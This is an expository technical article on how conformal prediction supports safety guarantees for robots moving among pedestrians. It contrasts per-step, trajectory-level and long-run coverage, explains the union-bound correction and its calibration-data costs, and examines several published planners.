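# Per-step, trajectory-level and long-run average coverage in conformal safety guarantees

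## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and for which event?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that draws a region around a model's prediction and bounds the probability that the true value falls outside it. The bound holds for any model, including neural networks, and any data distribution, as long as the data satisfy a symmetry condition called exchangeability, defined below. The user chooses the failure level δ, the largest acceptable probability of error. A δ of 0.05 gives regions that contain the true value with probability at least 95%. Engineers in control and robotics use the method to attach safety guarantees to systems with learned components.

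Suppose a delivery robot crosses a square among pedestrians. One run from start to finish, called an episode, lasts 100 time steps, and the robot must stay at least half a metre from everyone throughout. A single step at a distance of 0.4 metres violates this requirement. A trained model predicts where the pedestrians will be, and conformal prediction supplies a 95% disc around each predicted position. However, the 95% can refer to a single step, such as step 40, to all 100 steps together, or to the average over a very long sequence of steps. All three are called "coverage".

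*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gathered the theory in the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

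### Split conformal prediction

The original procedure, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate value of the unknown quantity, which is impractical with a neural network. Split conformal prediction trains the model once and holds back some of the data. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, uses only the split version.

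1. Train the predictor on one part of the data. Set aside n further examples that play no role in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a prediction was bad. For the robot this is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position of a pedestrian. With several pedestrians, take the largest of their distances.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
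4. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let the radius q be the k-th smallest score. The region for a new case contains every value whose score would be at most q. With distance as the score, that is a disc of radius q around the predicted position.

Suppose 19 calibration examples have these errors in metres: 0.06, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.16, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.74. With δ = 0.05, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the radius is the largest error, 0.74 metres. With δ = 0.10, k is 18 and the radius is 0.61 metres.

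The proof that this radius gives 95% uses ranks. The new score and the n calibration scores make n+1 scores, and we assume for now that no two are equal. Exchangeability means that any reordering of the n+1 examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the new score has each rank from 1 to n+1 with probability 1/(n+1).

The disc covers the new position exactly when the new score is at most q, and this is the same as the new score having rank k or lower among all n+1. To see it, suppose that the new score does have rank k or lower. Then at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score, which is q, lies above it. If the rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below the new one, q is among them, and the disc misses. The probability of coverage is therefore the number of favourable ranks over the number of all ranks:

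P(new score ≤ q) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−δ.

With the 19 errors above, the disc misses only if the new error is larger than every recorded one, which has a probability of one in twenty. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1−δ by at most 1/(n+1), so the method is not very conservative.

The "+1" counts the new example as one of the ranked items, and it matters when there are few calibration examples. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) omits it and obtains a coverage of ⌈n(1−δ)⌉/(n+1). For 20 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, that is 19/21, or 90.5%. Including the "+1" selects the 20th score instead of the 19th and gives 20/21, or 95.2%.

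The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor produces large errors on the calibration set and hence large discs, which cover just as often as those of a good predictor. The proof also allows any score, but the score strongly affects the size and shape of the regions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues regard it as the most important choice in practice. For example, dividing the error by an estimate of how hard the case is gives small discs for people who walk straight and large ones for people who hesitate.

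The proof does require the calibration examples and the new one to be treated the same way. If the predictor had trained on the calibration examples, its errors on them would be too small, and the new error would tend to rank high among them. A subtler mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to train two predictors and keep the one with the lower error on the calibration set. That choice already uses the calibration data, so 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

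There is also a smallest usable calibration set. The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k ≤ n, that is, if (n+1)(1−δ) ≤ n. Rearranging gives

(n+1)δ ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

For δ = 0.05 this means at least 19 examples, exactly the number the robot above has. With 18 examples, k would be ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, but there is no 19th score. Even the largest of the 18 scores is too small a radius, because a new error exceeds it with probability 1/19, about 5.3%. By convention, the radius is then infinite, so the disc is the whole plane, which certainly contains the pedestrian but is of no use to a planner. A δ of 0.01 needs at least 99 examples and a δ of 0.001 at least 999.

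### From time steps to trajectories

We have not yet said what counts as an "example", and for a robot the choice matters. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Consecutive time steps of one episode are not exchangeable. A pedestrian at step 41 is within a stride of where she was at step 40, and shuffling the steps would break that continuity. The prediction errors also follow a pattern in time. When somebody turns unexpectedly, the predictor is wrong for several steps in a row, and a forecast made at the start of the episode usually gets worse the further ahead it reaches.

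Suppose the forecast error grows by exactly 2 centimetres per step in every episode. An engineer who calibrates on steps 1 to 19 of the current episode obtains a radius of 0.38 metres. At step 20 the error is 0.40 metres, so the disc always misses, although the nominal probability of a miss was 5%. The rank argument fails at its first step because the newest score is always the largest, so its rank is not uniform.

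Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, describe how earlier work solved this problem by calibrating on complete recorded episodes. Suppose n episodes are recorded independently, and call the sequence of states in each a trajectory. The trajectories are exchangeable even though the steps inside them are not. For step 40, each recorded trajectory supplies one score, its error at that step. These n scores and the new episode's error at step 40 are exchangeable, so the proof applies unchanged. The dependence between steps 40 and 41 doesn't affect the guarantee, because the calibration for step 40 uses only step-40 errors. In the made-up case, every recorded error at step 20 is 0.40 metres, so the radius is 0.40 metres and the disc covers the true position.

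Each trajectory now counts as one data point. Nineteen recorded episodes of 100 steps contain 1,900 positions but provide only 19 data points, just enough for a guarantee with δ = 0.05 at any one step.

The new episode must also come from the same distribution as the recordings, so recordings from quiet weekdays don't support a claim about a market day. Less obviously, the robot itself may change the distribution, since people may walk differently when a machine approaches them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) assume that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, the source of the pedestrian setting here. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption once a controller acts on the regions.

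### Three guarantees

A miss is a time step at which the true value falls outside its region. To compare the three kinds of guarantee, let M_t = 1 if step t is a miss and M_t = 0 otherwise, and let T be the number of steps.

| Guarantee | In symbols | For the robot, with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step marginal coverage | For every t from 1 to T: P(M_t = 1) ≤ δ | Name any step, say step 40. At that step the disc misses in at most 5% of episodes. |
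| Trajectory-level coverage (also: simultaneous coverage) | P(M_t = 1 for some t from 1 to T) ≤ δ | At most 5% of episodes contain any miss at all. |
| Long-run average coverage | (M_1 + … + M_T)/T → δ as T → ∞ | As the run gets longer and longer, the share of steps with a miss settles at 5%. |

Per-step and trajectory-level coverage differ only in the order of two phrases. Per-step coverage means that for every step, with probability at least 95%, the disc covers. Trajectory-level coverage means that with probability at least 95%, for every step, the disc covers. The per-step version fixes the step before taking the probability, so the 5% of episodes that miss at step 40 may be different episodes from the 5% that miss at step 41. Under the trajectory-level version, at most 5% of episodes have one or more misses.

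The three guarantees can be compared on a grid with one row for each episode, one column for each of the 100 steps, and a cross in every square where there was a miss. Per-step coverage limits the crosses in each column to 5% of the rows. Trajectory-level coverage limits the rows that contain any cross to 5%. Long-run average coverage applies to a single endless row and fixes the share of its squares that have a cross. Trajectory-level coverage implies per-step coverage, since a miss at step 40 is also a miss somewhere in the episode. The reverse does not hold, because under per-step coverage the share of episodes with a miss depends on whether the misses are concentrated in a few episodes or spread over many.

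The safety requirement on the robot belongs in the trajectory-level column of this comparison. Lindemann and colleagues, in the planning paper, define their problem as choosing control inputs such that

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1−δ,

where x_t is the state of the robot, Y_t the state of the pedestrians, and c a function that is negative when the robot is too close, for instance the distance minus 0.5 metres. "For all t" stands inside the probability. The same paper contains both kinds of statement about the regions, a lemma for one future step and a theorem for all steps of the episode, and the safety proof uses the theorem.

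What counts as a miss also depends on when the forecast was made. The disc for step 40 may come from a forecast made at time zero, 40 steps ahead, or at step 39, one step ahead. Lindemann and colleagues prove trajectory-level coverage separately for the forecasts made at time zero and for the whole series of one-step-ahead forecasts. A robot that fixes its path before setting off needs coverage of the forecasts made at time zero. The one-step version matters for model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again.

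Long-run average coverage concerns one sequence of steps rather than a population of episodes. Gibbs and Candès prove that their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), achieves it with probability one. ACI enlarges the regions after a miss and shrinks them after a hit. Their proof puts no condition on how the data arise, so the steps need not be exchangeable. This makes the guarantee attractive for a robot that faces changes in crowd density or weather.

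A guarantee about the limit as T goes to infinity does not, by itself, bound the misses in any particular stretch of 100 steps. And because the share of misses tends to exactly 5%, a method that satisfies the guarantee keeps missing indefinitely. Gibbs and Candès tried ACI on forecasts of stock-market volatility, where controlling the error rate over years makes sense. Cleaveland and colleagues judge guarantees of this type weaker than those of standard conformal prediction, and insufficient for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars. That judgement is hard to dispute for the robot's requirement as stated.

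### What "marginal" means

Textbooks describe the 95% as "marginal" coverage, which in conformal prediction means that the probability averages over everything random in the procedure, including both the calibration data and the new case. Trajectory-level coverage is also marginal, with the average taken over the recorded episodes and the new episode. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives the example of a robot whose scores measure its performance in separate runs. The guarantee holds on average over the runs and does not certify an individual one.

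A valid test of a marginal guarantee therefore has to redraw the calibration data for every trial. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues does this in a small simulation, in which a robot must visit two places whose locations it knows only through noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. In each of 500 trials, they drew a fresh calibration set, computed the radius for δ = 0.05, drew one new case, and recorded whether the radius covered it. The radius covered 96.3% of new cases with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 trials, chance alone moves such a figure by about one percentage point, so all three, including the 94.7%, are consistent with the nominal 95%.

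A company that records its calibration episodes once and uses the resulting radius for a year has only one calibration set, unlike this simulation. The true coverage of its radius is somewhat above or below 95%, and gets closer to 95% as the set grows.

Averaging over new cases can also hide poor coverage in one group. Suppose 90% of the episodes involve only adults, and the discs cover in all of them, while 10% involve children, who move more erratically, and the discs cover in half. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, so the guarantee holds, but few people would accept it as a safety case for a square next to a school. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage can be uneven across subgroups in this way. We can calibrate separately for a few large groups, but according to the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, nobody can guarantee coverage for every possible input separately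 without further assumptions, such as a finite set of inputs.

### A region is not yet an action

All of this concerns where the pedestrians are. A disc that covers the pedestrian does nothing for her if the robot drives through it, so a safety claim needs a further step that ties the robot's motion to the discs. The step in the planning paper by Lindemann and colleagues is a constraint on the planner: at each future step the robot must keep its safety distance from the predicted position plus the radius of the disc. With a radius of 0.74 metres and a safety distance of 0.5 metres, the robot must stay at least 1.24 metres from the predicted position. If the disc covers, the actual pedestrian is at most 0.74 metres from the prediction, and by the triangle inequality

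distance to the pedestrian ≥ 1.24 − 0.74 = 0.5 metres.

A violation at a given step thus requires a miss at that step. If the planner finds a path that satisfies the constraint at all 100 steps, and the robot's motion doesn't affect the pedestrians' behaviour, the probability of a violation during the episode is at most the probability of at least one miss, which trajectory-level coverage bounds by δ. The actual violation rate will usually be lower, because a miss far from the robot doesn't cause a violation.

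The planner may also find no such path. Forecasts made at the start are less accurate for later steps, so the discs for those steps are larger, and in a crowd they can block every route. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have no solution when the path is fixed in advance, which is one reason their controller replans at every step.

The inequality works with any of the discs, but the resulting bound is of the same kind as the discs' coverage. Discs with only per-step coverage guarantee only that the robot is too close with probability at most 5% at step 40, at most 5% at step 41, and so on for each step separately.

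## If every step is covered, how likely is an episode without a miss?

Suppose that the discs in the square have 95% per-step coverage and no other guarantee. The expected number of missed steps in an episode of 100 steps is then

E[M_1 + … + M_100] = P(M_1 = 1) + … + P(M_100 = 1) = 100 × 0.05 = 5.

Expectations add up whether or not the events depend on one another, so the answer is 5 for every possible pattern of misses. (Strictly, the miss probability may be slightly below 5%, but with plenty of calibration data the difference is negligible.)

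The share of episodes that contain a miss does depend on the pattern. Let N be the number of missed steps in an episode. Episodes without a miss add nothing to the average of N, so

5 = P(N ≥ 1) × (average N among episodes with at least one miss).

If episodes average five misses overall, and those with at least one miss average 50, only one episode in ten has a miss. If those with at least one miss average 6 instead, five episodes in six have a miss.

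### From 95% down to zero

An episode without a miss is most likely when the misses at different steps all occur in the same episodes. Suppose the robot's camera is out of focus in 5% of episodes, and the discs miss at all 100 steps in those episodes and never in the others. Each step then has a 5% miss probability, and 95% of episodes have no miss. That share can't be higher, because an episode without a miss has no miss at step 40, for example, and only 95% of episodes have no miss at that step.

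If instead each step has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability that a 100-step episode has no miss is 0.95^100, or about 0.006.

The probability of an episode without a miss can be lower than under independence, and can even be zero. Suppose a number U is drawn uniformly from 1 to 20 at the start of each episode, and the discs miss at steps U, U+20, U+40, U+60 and U+80. Step 47 is then a miss only if U = 7, which has probability 1/20. Every other step is also a miss for exactly one value of U, so each step has a miss probability of exactly 5% and per-step coverage holds. Yet every episode contains five misses. A sensor that drops one frame in 20 could produce something close to this.

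Calibration does not remove the pattern. Suppose the forecast error is 0.8 metres at the five bad steps and 0.2 metres at all others, and an engineer records 10,000 episodes and calibrates each step separately with δ = 0.06. At each step, about 9,500 of the recorded errors are 0.2 metres and about 500 are 0.8 metres. The radius is the 9,401st smallest error, which is 0.2 metres. Each disc then misses in 5% of episodes, within its permitted 6%, but every episode still has a miss at each of its five bad steps.

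Pedestrian forecasts probably lie somewhere between these extremes, since their misses tend to cluster in time. Suppose that misses come only in runs of ten steps. Five expected misses then amount to half a run per episode, and the formula above puts the chance of any miss at 5/10 = 50% or less. It is 50% when no episode contains two runs. If runs start at random, some episodes have two or three and more episodes have none. The number of runs then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. (Both figures ignore runs that the start or end of the episode cuts short.)

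| How the misses fall, at 5% per step over 100 steps | Average misses in an episode that has any | Episodes without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| All steps miss together | 100 | 95% |
| Runs of ten, starting at random | 12.7 | 61% |
| Runs of ten, at most one per episode | 10 | 50% |
| Independent steps | 5.03 | 0.6% |
| Every 20th step, random offset | 5 | 0% |

In general, if each of T steps has a miss probability of δ, the probability of an episode without a miss is between max(0, 1 − Tδ) and 1 − δ. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the lower bound as 1 − min{1, kα} for k consecutive steps with failure level α. At α = 5%, this bound reaches zero at 20 steps. For a robot that updates ten times a second, 95% per-step coverage therefore doesn't guarantee any chance of completing a two-second manoeuvre without a miss.

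Recent papers tend to distinguish per-step from trajectory-level coverage explicitly. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026), which tracks moving systems from noisy sensor readings, defines both "sample-wise" and "trajectory-wise" coverage and leaves the choice to the application. It describes sample-wise coverage as "ensuring coverage independently at each time instant". Here "independently" has to mean "separately", because nothing in the definition supports the statistical independence needed to calculate the chance of 100 steps without a miss as 0.95^100. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) likewise warns that coverage at each forecast horizon does not give simultaneous coverage across horizons.

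### Splitting the failure level over the steps

The standard repair is to make each step's miss probability so small that even the worst pattern is acceptable. For an episode of T steps, calibrate every step at δ/T instead of δ. With T = 100 and δ = 0.05, each disc may miss in 0.05% of episodes. Then

P(M_t = 1 for some t) ≤ P(M_1 = 1) + … + P(M_T = 1) ≤ T × δ/T = δ.

The first inequality is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. On the grid of episodes and steps, each column now has crosses in at most 0.05% of the rows. Even if no row had more than one cross, at most 100 × 0.05% = 5% of the rows would have a cross. This holds however the misses depend on each other, so it also covers the random-offset pattern. Statisticians call the division by T a Bonferroni correction.

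The price is partly in data. A failure level of δ needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration examples, so a level of δ/T needs at least

n ≥ T/δ − 1.

For the robot, separate thresholds for each step need 100/0.05 − 1 = 1,999 recorded episodes. A single score for the whole episode, such as the largest error at any step, needs only 19. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same comparison for a monitor that checks a generative model at each of 18 steps and may raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. Separate thresholds need 359 calibration runs, and one threshold for the maximum needs 19.

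The discs also grow, by an amount that depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the error in each of the two directions is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a 95% disc has a radius of 0.73 metres and a 99.95% disc has a radius of 1.17 metres. If the tail falls off exponentially, going from 95% to 99.95% multiplies the radius by about 2.5. With exactly 1,999 episodes, the radius for each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so one unusual episode can set it.

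Whether this caution is necessary depends on how the misses are related. After the correction, the expected number of missed steps per episode is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. By the formula at the beginning of the section, if misses come in runs of ten, at most 0.05/10 = 0.5% of episodes contain one, a tenth of what the user was willing to accept. If all 100 steps miss together, the figure is 0.05%. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026), which treats the joint prediction of several lifetimes, shows that the sum of the individual miss probabilities exceeds the probability of at least one miss exactly when two or more misses can occur together.

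Knowing that the steps are independent would hardly help. If each of 100 steps has an independent 0.05% chance of a miss, an episode contains a miss with probability 1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.88%, already close to the 5% allowed. Proving independence would let an engineer raise the allowed miss rate per step only from 0.05% to 0.0513%, which would still require 1,950 calibration episodes. A larger improvement is possible when misses tend to cluster (positive dependence), which a single score for the whole trajectory can exploit.

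### The planner of Lindemann and colleagues

Lindemann and colleagues build their controller, described above, on the δ/T correction. Others had already applied this correction to recurrent neural network forecasts. The new result was a proof that it makes a replanning robot safe.

Write Ŷ(τ|t) for the forecast of the pedestrians' positions at step τ made at time t, and C(τ|t) for the radius around it. This radius is the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ/T)⌉-th smallest calibration error for that pair of times, computed before the robot sets off. During the episode, the controller observes the pedestrians at each time t, forecasts their positions up to H steps ahead, and looks for the cheapest sequence of control inputs that satisfies

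c(x_τ, Ŷ(τ|t)) ≥ L × C(τ|t) for τ = t+1, …, t+H.

As usual in MPC, it applies only the first input before planning again.

The constant L turns an error in metres into an error in the safety function c. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if it changes by at most L for each unit by which its argument moves, here

|c(x, y′) − c(x, y″)| ≤ L × ‖y′ − y″‖.

When c is the distance to a pedestrian minus 0.5 metres, L is 1, because a pedestrian who moves by one metre changes the distance by at most one metre. With a radius of 0.74 metres, the robot must then stay at least 1.24 metres from the predicted position. The general form also handles requirements other than avoiding collisions. For example, a guide robot that must stay within 3 metres of the person it accompanies has c = 3 − distance, again with L = 1, so the planner must keep it within 2.26 metres of the person's predicted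 position.

If the disc covers, the forecast error is at most C(τ|t), and hence

c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ c(x_τ, Ŷ(τ|t)) − L × ‖Y_τ − Ŷ(τ|t)‖ ≥ L × C(τ|t) − L × C(τ|t) = 0.

So the margin converts coverage into safety one step at a time, and trajectory-level coverage converts it for the whole episode.

A robot that fixes its path at time zero needs only the T discs made then, but one that replans uses many more. With T = 100 and H = 10, there are 955 combinations of planning time and forecast step. If the proof needed all 955 discs to cover, the union bound would require a miscoverage level of δ/955 for each disc and at least 19,099 calibration episodes.

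The proof needs only 100 of them. The robot's position at step t+1 follows from its state and input at time t. That input satisfied the constraint for τ = t+1, which involves the one-step-ahead disc C(t+1|t), so the robot is safe at step t+1 if this disc covers. This holds at every t, so the whole episode is safe if all T one-step-ahead discs cover, and the δ/T correction makes the probability of this at least 1−δ. The other discs in each plan influence where the robot heads and whether the planner finds a path. A miss in one of them does not by itself make the robot unsafe, because the robot replans before it reaches that step.

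The result holds even though the robot chooses its position after seeing the pedestrians' past movements, on which the forecast errors also depend. Whether the T discs cover depends only on the pedestrians' trajectories, as long as the pedestrians do not react to the robot. In an episode where all the discs cover, every position that satisfies the constraint is safe, however the robot chose it. The result also assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step.

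### What happened in simulation

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In both, the predictor was a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that accounts for how pedestrians influence each other.

In the first, three pedestrians moved according to ORCA, a model of how people avoid one another in a crowd. The 4,500 simulated trajectories were split into 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each episode had 20 steps of an eighth of a second, and δ = 0.05 was split evenly across them, giving each step a failure level of 0.25%. The radius at each step was therefore the fifth largest of the 2,000 calibration errors for that step. In 498 of the 500 test trajectories, all 20 discs computed at time zero covered the pedestrians.

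Of the test episodes, 99.6% had no miss, against a required 95%. At a miss rate of 0.25% per step, we would expect about 25 missed steps among the 10,000 in the test set, and if they were independent, they would fall in about 24 different episodes. Only two episodes had any. Either there were far fewer missed steps than expected, which a lucky calibration set could explain, or the misses came in long runs. Lindemann and colleagues do not give the number of missed steps, but clustering is the more natural explanation for pedestrian forecasts, and they name the union bound as a likely source of conservatism.

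Replanning also lowered the cost, which penalises high speeds and so indirectly long detours. Averaged over the 500 test trajectories, the cost was 367.1 with replanning and 414 with the controller that fixes its path at time zero. The one-step discs are smaller than those for distant steps, so the replanning robot could take a more direct path to its goal at the same nominal level of safety.

In the second setting, a self-driving car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The experiment used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the controller replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. Planning the whole run at the start was infeasible. With replanning, the car violated the safety constraint in one of the 100 test runs. The one-step discs covered the pedestrians at 99.985%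 of steps, above the per-step target of 1 − 0.05/30 = 99.83%.

Lindemann and colleagues regard the single violation as confirmation of their theorem, under which at most 5 runs in 100 should fail on average. But the controller they ran in CARLA differs from the theorem's in several ways, and they acknowledge most of these as practical compromises.

A run of 30 seconds at two decisions per second has 60 steps, but the paper divides δ by T = 30. Each one-step disc has a failure level of 0.05/30, so the union bound over 60 steps gives a miss probability of at most 60 × 0.05/30 = 10%. The theorem supports a claim of 90% for the whole run, or of 95% for half of it. The paper attributes dividing by 30 to the limited number of calibration trajectories, since CARLA generates data only in real time. But T = 60 requires only 1,199 trajectories, and 1,500 were available. With T = 60, the radius would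 have been the largest of the 1,500 errors instead of the second largest.

They also gave the optimiser slack variables, which let it violate a constraint, with a penalty, when it finds no other solution. The proof relies on the constraint holding at every step, so where the planner has used the slack, a disc that covers the pedestrian's position no longer implies that the car is safe. They added the slack because the car in CARLA did not move exactly as the planner's simple bicycle model predicted. This mismatch also departs from the theorem, which assumes that the car's next position is known exactly. The margin L × C(τ|t) accounts only for errors in the pedestrian forecast.

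Finally, the theorem has a separate radius for each planning time. For a forecast a given number of steps ahead, the radii were similar across planning times, and Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest of them throughout. At every other time the disc is smaller than the calibration requires, and the miss probability may be above δ/T. Using the largest radius would have preserved the guarantee and, if the radii really were similar, made the discs only slightly larger.

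One violation in 100 runs is still direct evidence about this controller at this intersection. If each run contributes 60 steps, 99.985% per-step coverage amounts to about one missed step in the whole test set. These results are weaker evidence for the theorem, because a run that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions doesn't test the theorem, whether it succeeds or fails.

### Which number to divide by

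Dividing by 30 in a run of 60 steps is an example of a common problem. The number of steps H that a planner looks ahead is usually much smaller than the episode length T. Dividing by H instead of T gives smaller discs and needs less data, but it supports a different guarantee.

*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) divides the allowed failure probability δ by H, the number of steps in the planning window. Its controller assigns accurate but slow predictors to the obstacles that pose the greatest risk and predictors that need less computation to the rest. Following the proof of Lindemann and colleagues, Yang, Lee and Han show that each plan, if carried out, would avoid a given obstacle for the next H steps with probability at least 1−δ. This guarantee holds for one planning window, but the robot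 replans at every step, so an episode contains many windows. If H is 10 and δ is 0.05, each one-step disc has a failure level of 0.5%. Over an episode of 100 steps, the union bound then allows a miss with probability up to 100 × 0.5% = 50%, compared with 5% for a single window.

Dividing δ by T quickly increases the number of calibration trajectories needed. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) train a second neural network to correct the actions of an existing navigation policy so that it stays clear of the discs. Their algorithm divides δ = 0.01 by the episode length, T = 80, which requires 80/0.01 − 1 = 7,999 calibration trajectories. They have 1,000, so the radius should be infinite, yet their discs are finite. They may have divided by their look-ahead of H = 7 instead, which would need only 699 trajectories,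 and their written guarantee does refer to H steps.

In the experiments with four other moving agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10. Ten collisions in 1,000 runs is a rate of 1%, and Strawn and colleagues note that the results match their risk tolerance of 0.01. This agreement is a useful empirical finding, but it does not follow from the calibration. Some data are missing, and the filter is a trained network that satisfies the distance constraints only approximately, as they acknowledge.

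### Unequal risk budgets

The union bound allows unequal levels δ_1, …, δ_T, as long as they are fixed in advance and add up to at most δ. A designer might accept more risk at steps where the discs are large and in the way, and less at steps where a little extra margin does no harm.

The smallest share determines how many calibration episodes are needed. Suppose the robot's first 50 steps receive 0.02% each and the last 50 receive 0.08% each, which still totals 5%. A level of 0.02% needs 4,999 episodes instead of 1,999, so equal shares need the fewest episodes. However, a step that needs no disc needs no share. If the robot spends the first 60 steps behind a fence and only the last 40 among pedestrians, the designer can divide δ by 40, and 799 episodes are enough.

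Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, tested how the allocation of risk across steps affects a controller. He simulated a noisy system with one input and one output, predicted its output four steps ahead with a simple linear model, and calibrated a margin for each step from 120 recorded runs. He could ignore up to six of the largest errors in total, and ignoring more at a step makes its margin smaller and its risk larger. One allocation ignored 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors at the four steps, so the risk increased with time. Another ignored 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the third was nearly uniform. All three had the same total budget of 22%, which is an upper bound on the true risk, not the expected miss rate, and holds with 91% to 93% confidence over the draw of the calibration data.

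He repeated the calibration 1,000 times for each allocation and estimated the true probability that the output leaves its margins at any of the four steps. The average was between 6.1% and 6.3% for all three allocations. By the rank argument, a margin that ignores r of 120 errors has an expected miss probability of (r+1)/121, and these probabilities add up to 10/121, or 8.3%, for every allocation. The measured average is lower because some outputs miss at more than one step, and the sum counts those more than once.

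Under each allocation, the controller chose the largest constant input that kept the predicted output plus the margin below a limit for all four steps. The output rises during these steps, so the margin at the last step determines how large the input can be. When the risk increased with time, the average input was 0.349 and the true output exceeded the limit with a probability of 1.7%. These values were 0.333 and 1.2% with a uniform allocation, and 0.237 and 0.25% when the risk decreased with time. The designer can trade performance against actual violations without changing the certificate, so the certificate alone does not determine how safe the controller is.

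Calafiore also calibrated the largest error over the four steps with the same total budget. This gave slightly tighter margins, but the same margin at every step. A later version of the controller for moving obstacles, in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), divides each error by a scale for its step before taking the maximum, so the margins can differ between steps.

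Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, let the planner itself distribute the risk. Their robot moves on a grid. For each location and time, they compute a confidence level by counting the calibration episodes in which the largest forecast error was no greater than the distance from that location to the nearest predicted obstacle. If 970 of 1,000 errors are smaller, the location has a confidence of 97% at that time. A route passes through locations with confidence levels c_0, c_1, …, c_k, and their first theorem is the union bound with unequal terms:

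P(violation somewhere on the route) ≤ (1 − c_0) + (1 − c_1) + … + (1 − c_k).

The search weighs travel time against the sum of −log c over the route. When the level c is near one, −log c is almost equal to 1 − c, so the safety part of the search comes close to minimising the union bound. A route may pass near a pedestrian once, adding two percentage points to the bound, if it keeps well away for the rest of the time. But twenty checked times at 95% each bring the bound on the violation probability to 100%, so a useful guarantee for a long route needs nearly all of its levels to be far above 95%.

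The same paper has a second planner, for continuous space, that lowers the required confidence linearly with the forecast horizon, because distant forecasts are poor and the search would otherwise find no path. It executes only the first segment of each path before replanning, so the lower levels apply mostly to steps that the robot will plan again. However, its radii come from an adaptive online method that guarantees coverage on average over time, so the theorem about routes, which needs coverage at each time, does not apply. The experiments for both planners show individual runs, including one in which a planner without the adaptive discs collides, but do not include collision rates over many episodes.

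The theorem for the grid planner also doesn't fully cover how the planner is used, because conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a level chosen before looking at the calibration errors. The planner computes its levels from those errors, then picks the route on which they look best. Among thousands of candidate routes, some will look safer than they are because the calibration set happens to contain few large errors at the relevant times. This is the same mistake as choosing between two predictors by their calibration error, on a larger scale. The designer can avoid it by choosing the route and its levels on one set of recordings and computing the radii at those levels from another.

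## Can a single score cover a whole trajectory?

The union bound adds up the miss probabilities of all the steps, even when most misses fall in the same few episodes. An engineer can avoid the addition by giving each episode a single score. Let R_t be the forecast error at step t, and score each recorded episode by its largest error,

S = max(R_1, R_2, …, R_T).

With n recorded episodes, let C be the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, and draw a disc of radius C around the prediction at every step. The proof of trajectory-level coverage takes two lines:

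1. P(S ≤ C) ≥ 1−δ, because the recorded episodes and the new one are exchangeable and the rank argument applies to their scores.
2. S ≤ C exactly when R_t ≤ C for every t from 1 to T.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of steps, so 19 recorded episodes are enough for δ = 0.05 whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. Dependence between steps doesn't matter either, since each episode enters the calibration as one number. If no scores tie, coverage is at most 1/(n+1) above 1−δ, whereas under the union bound it can be as high as 1−δ/T.

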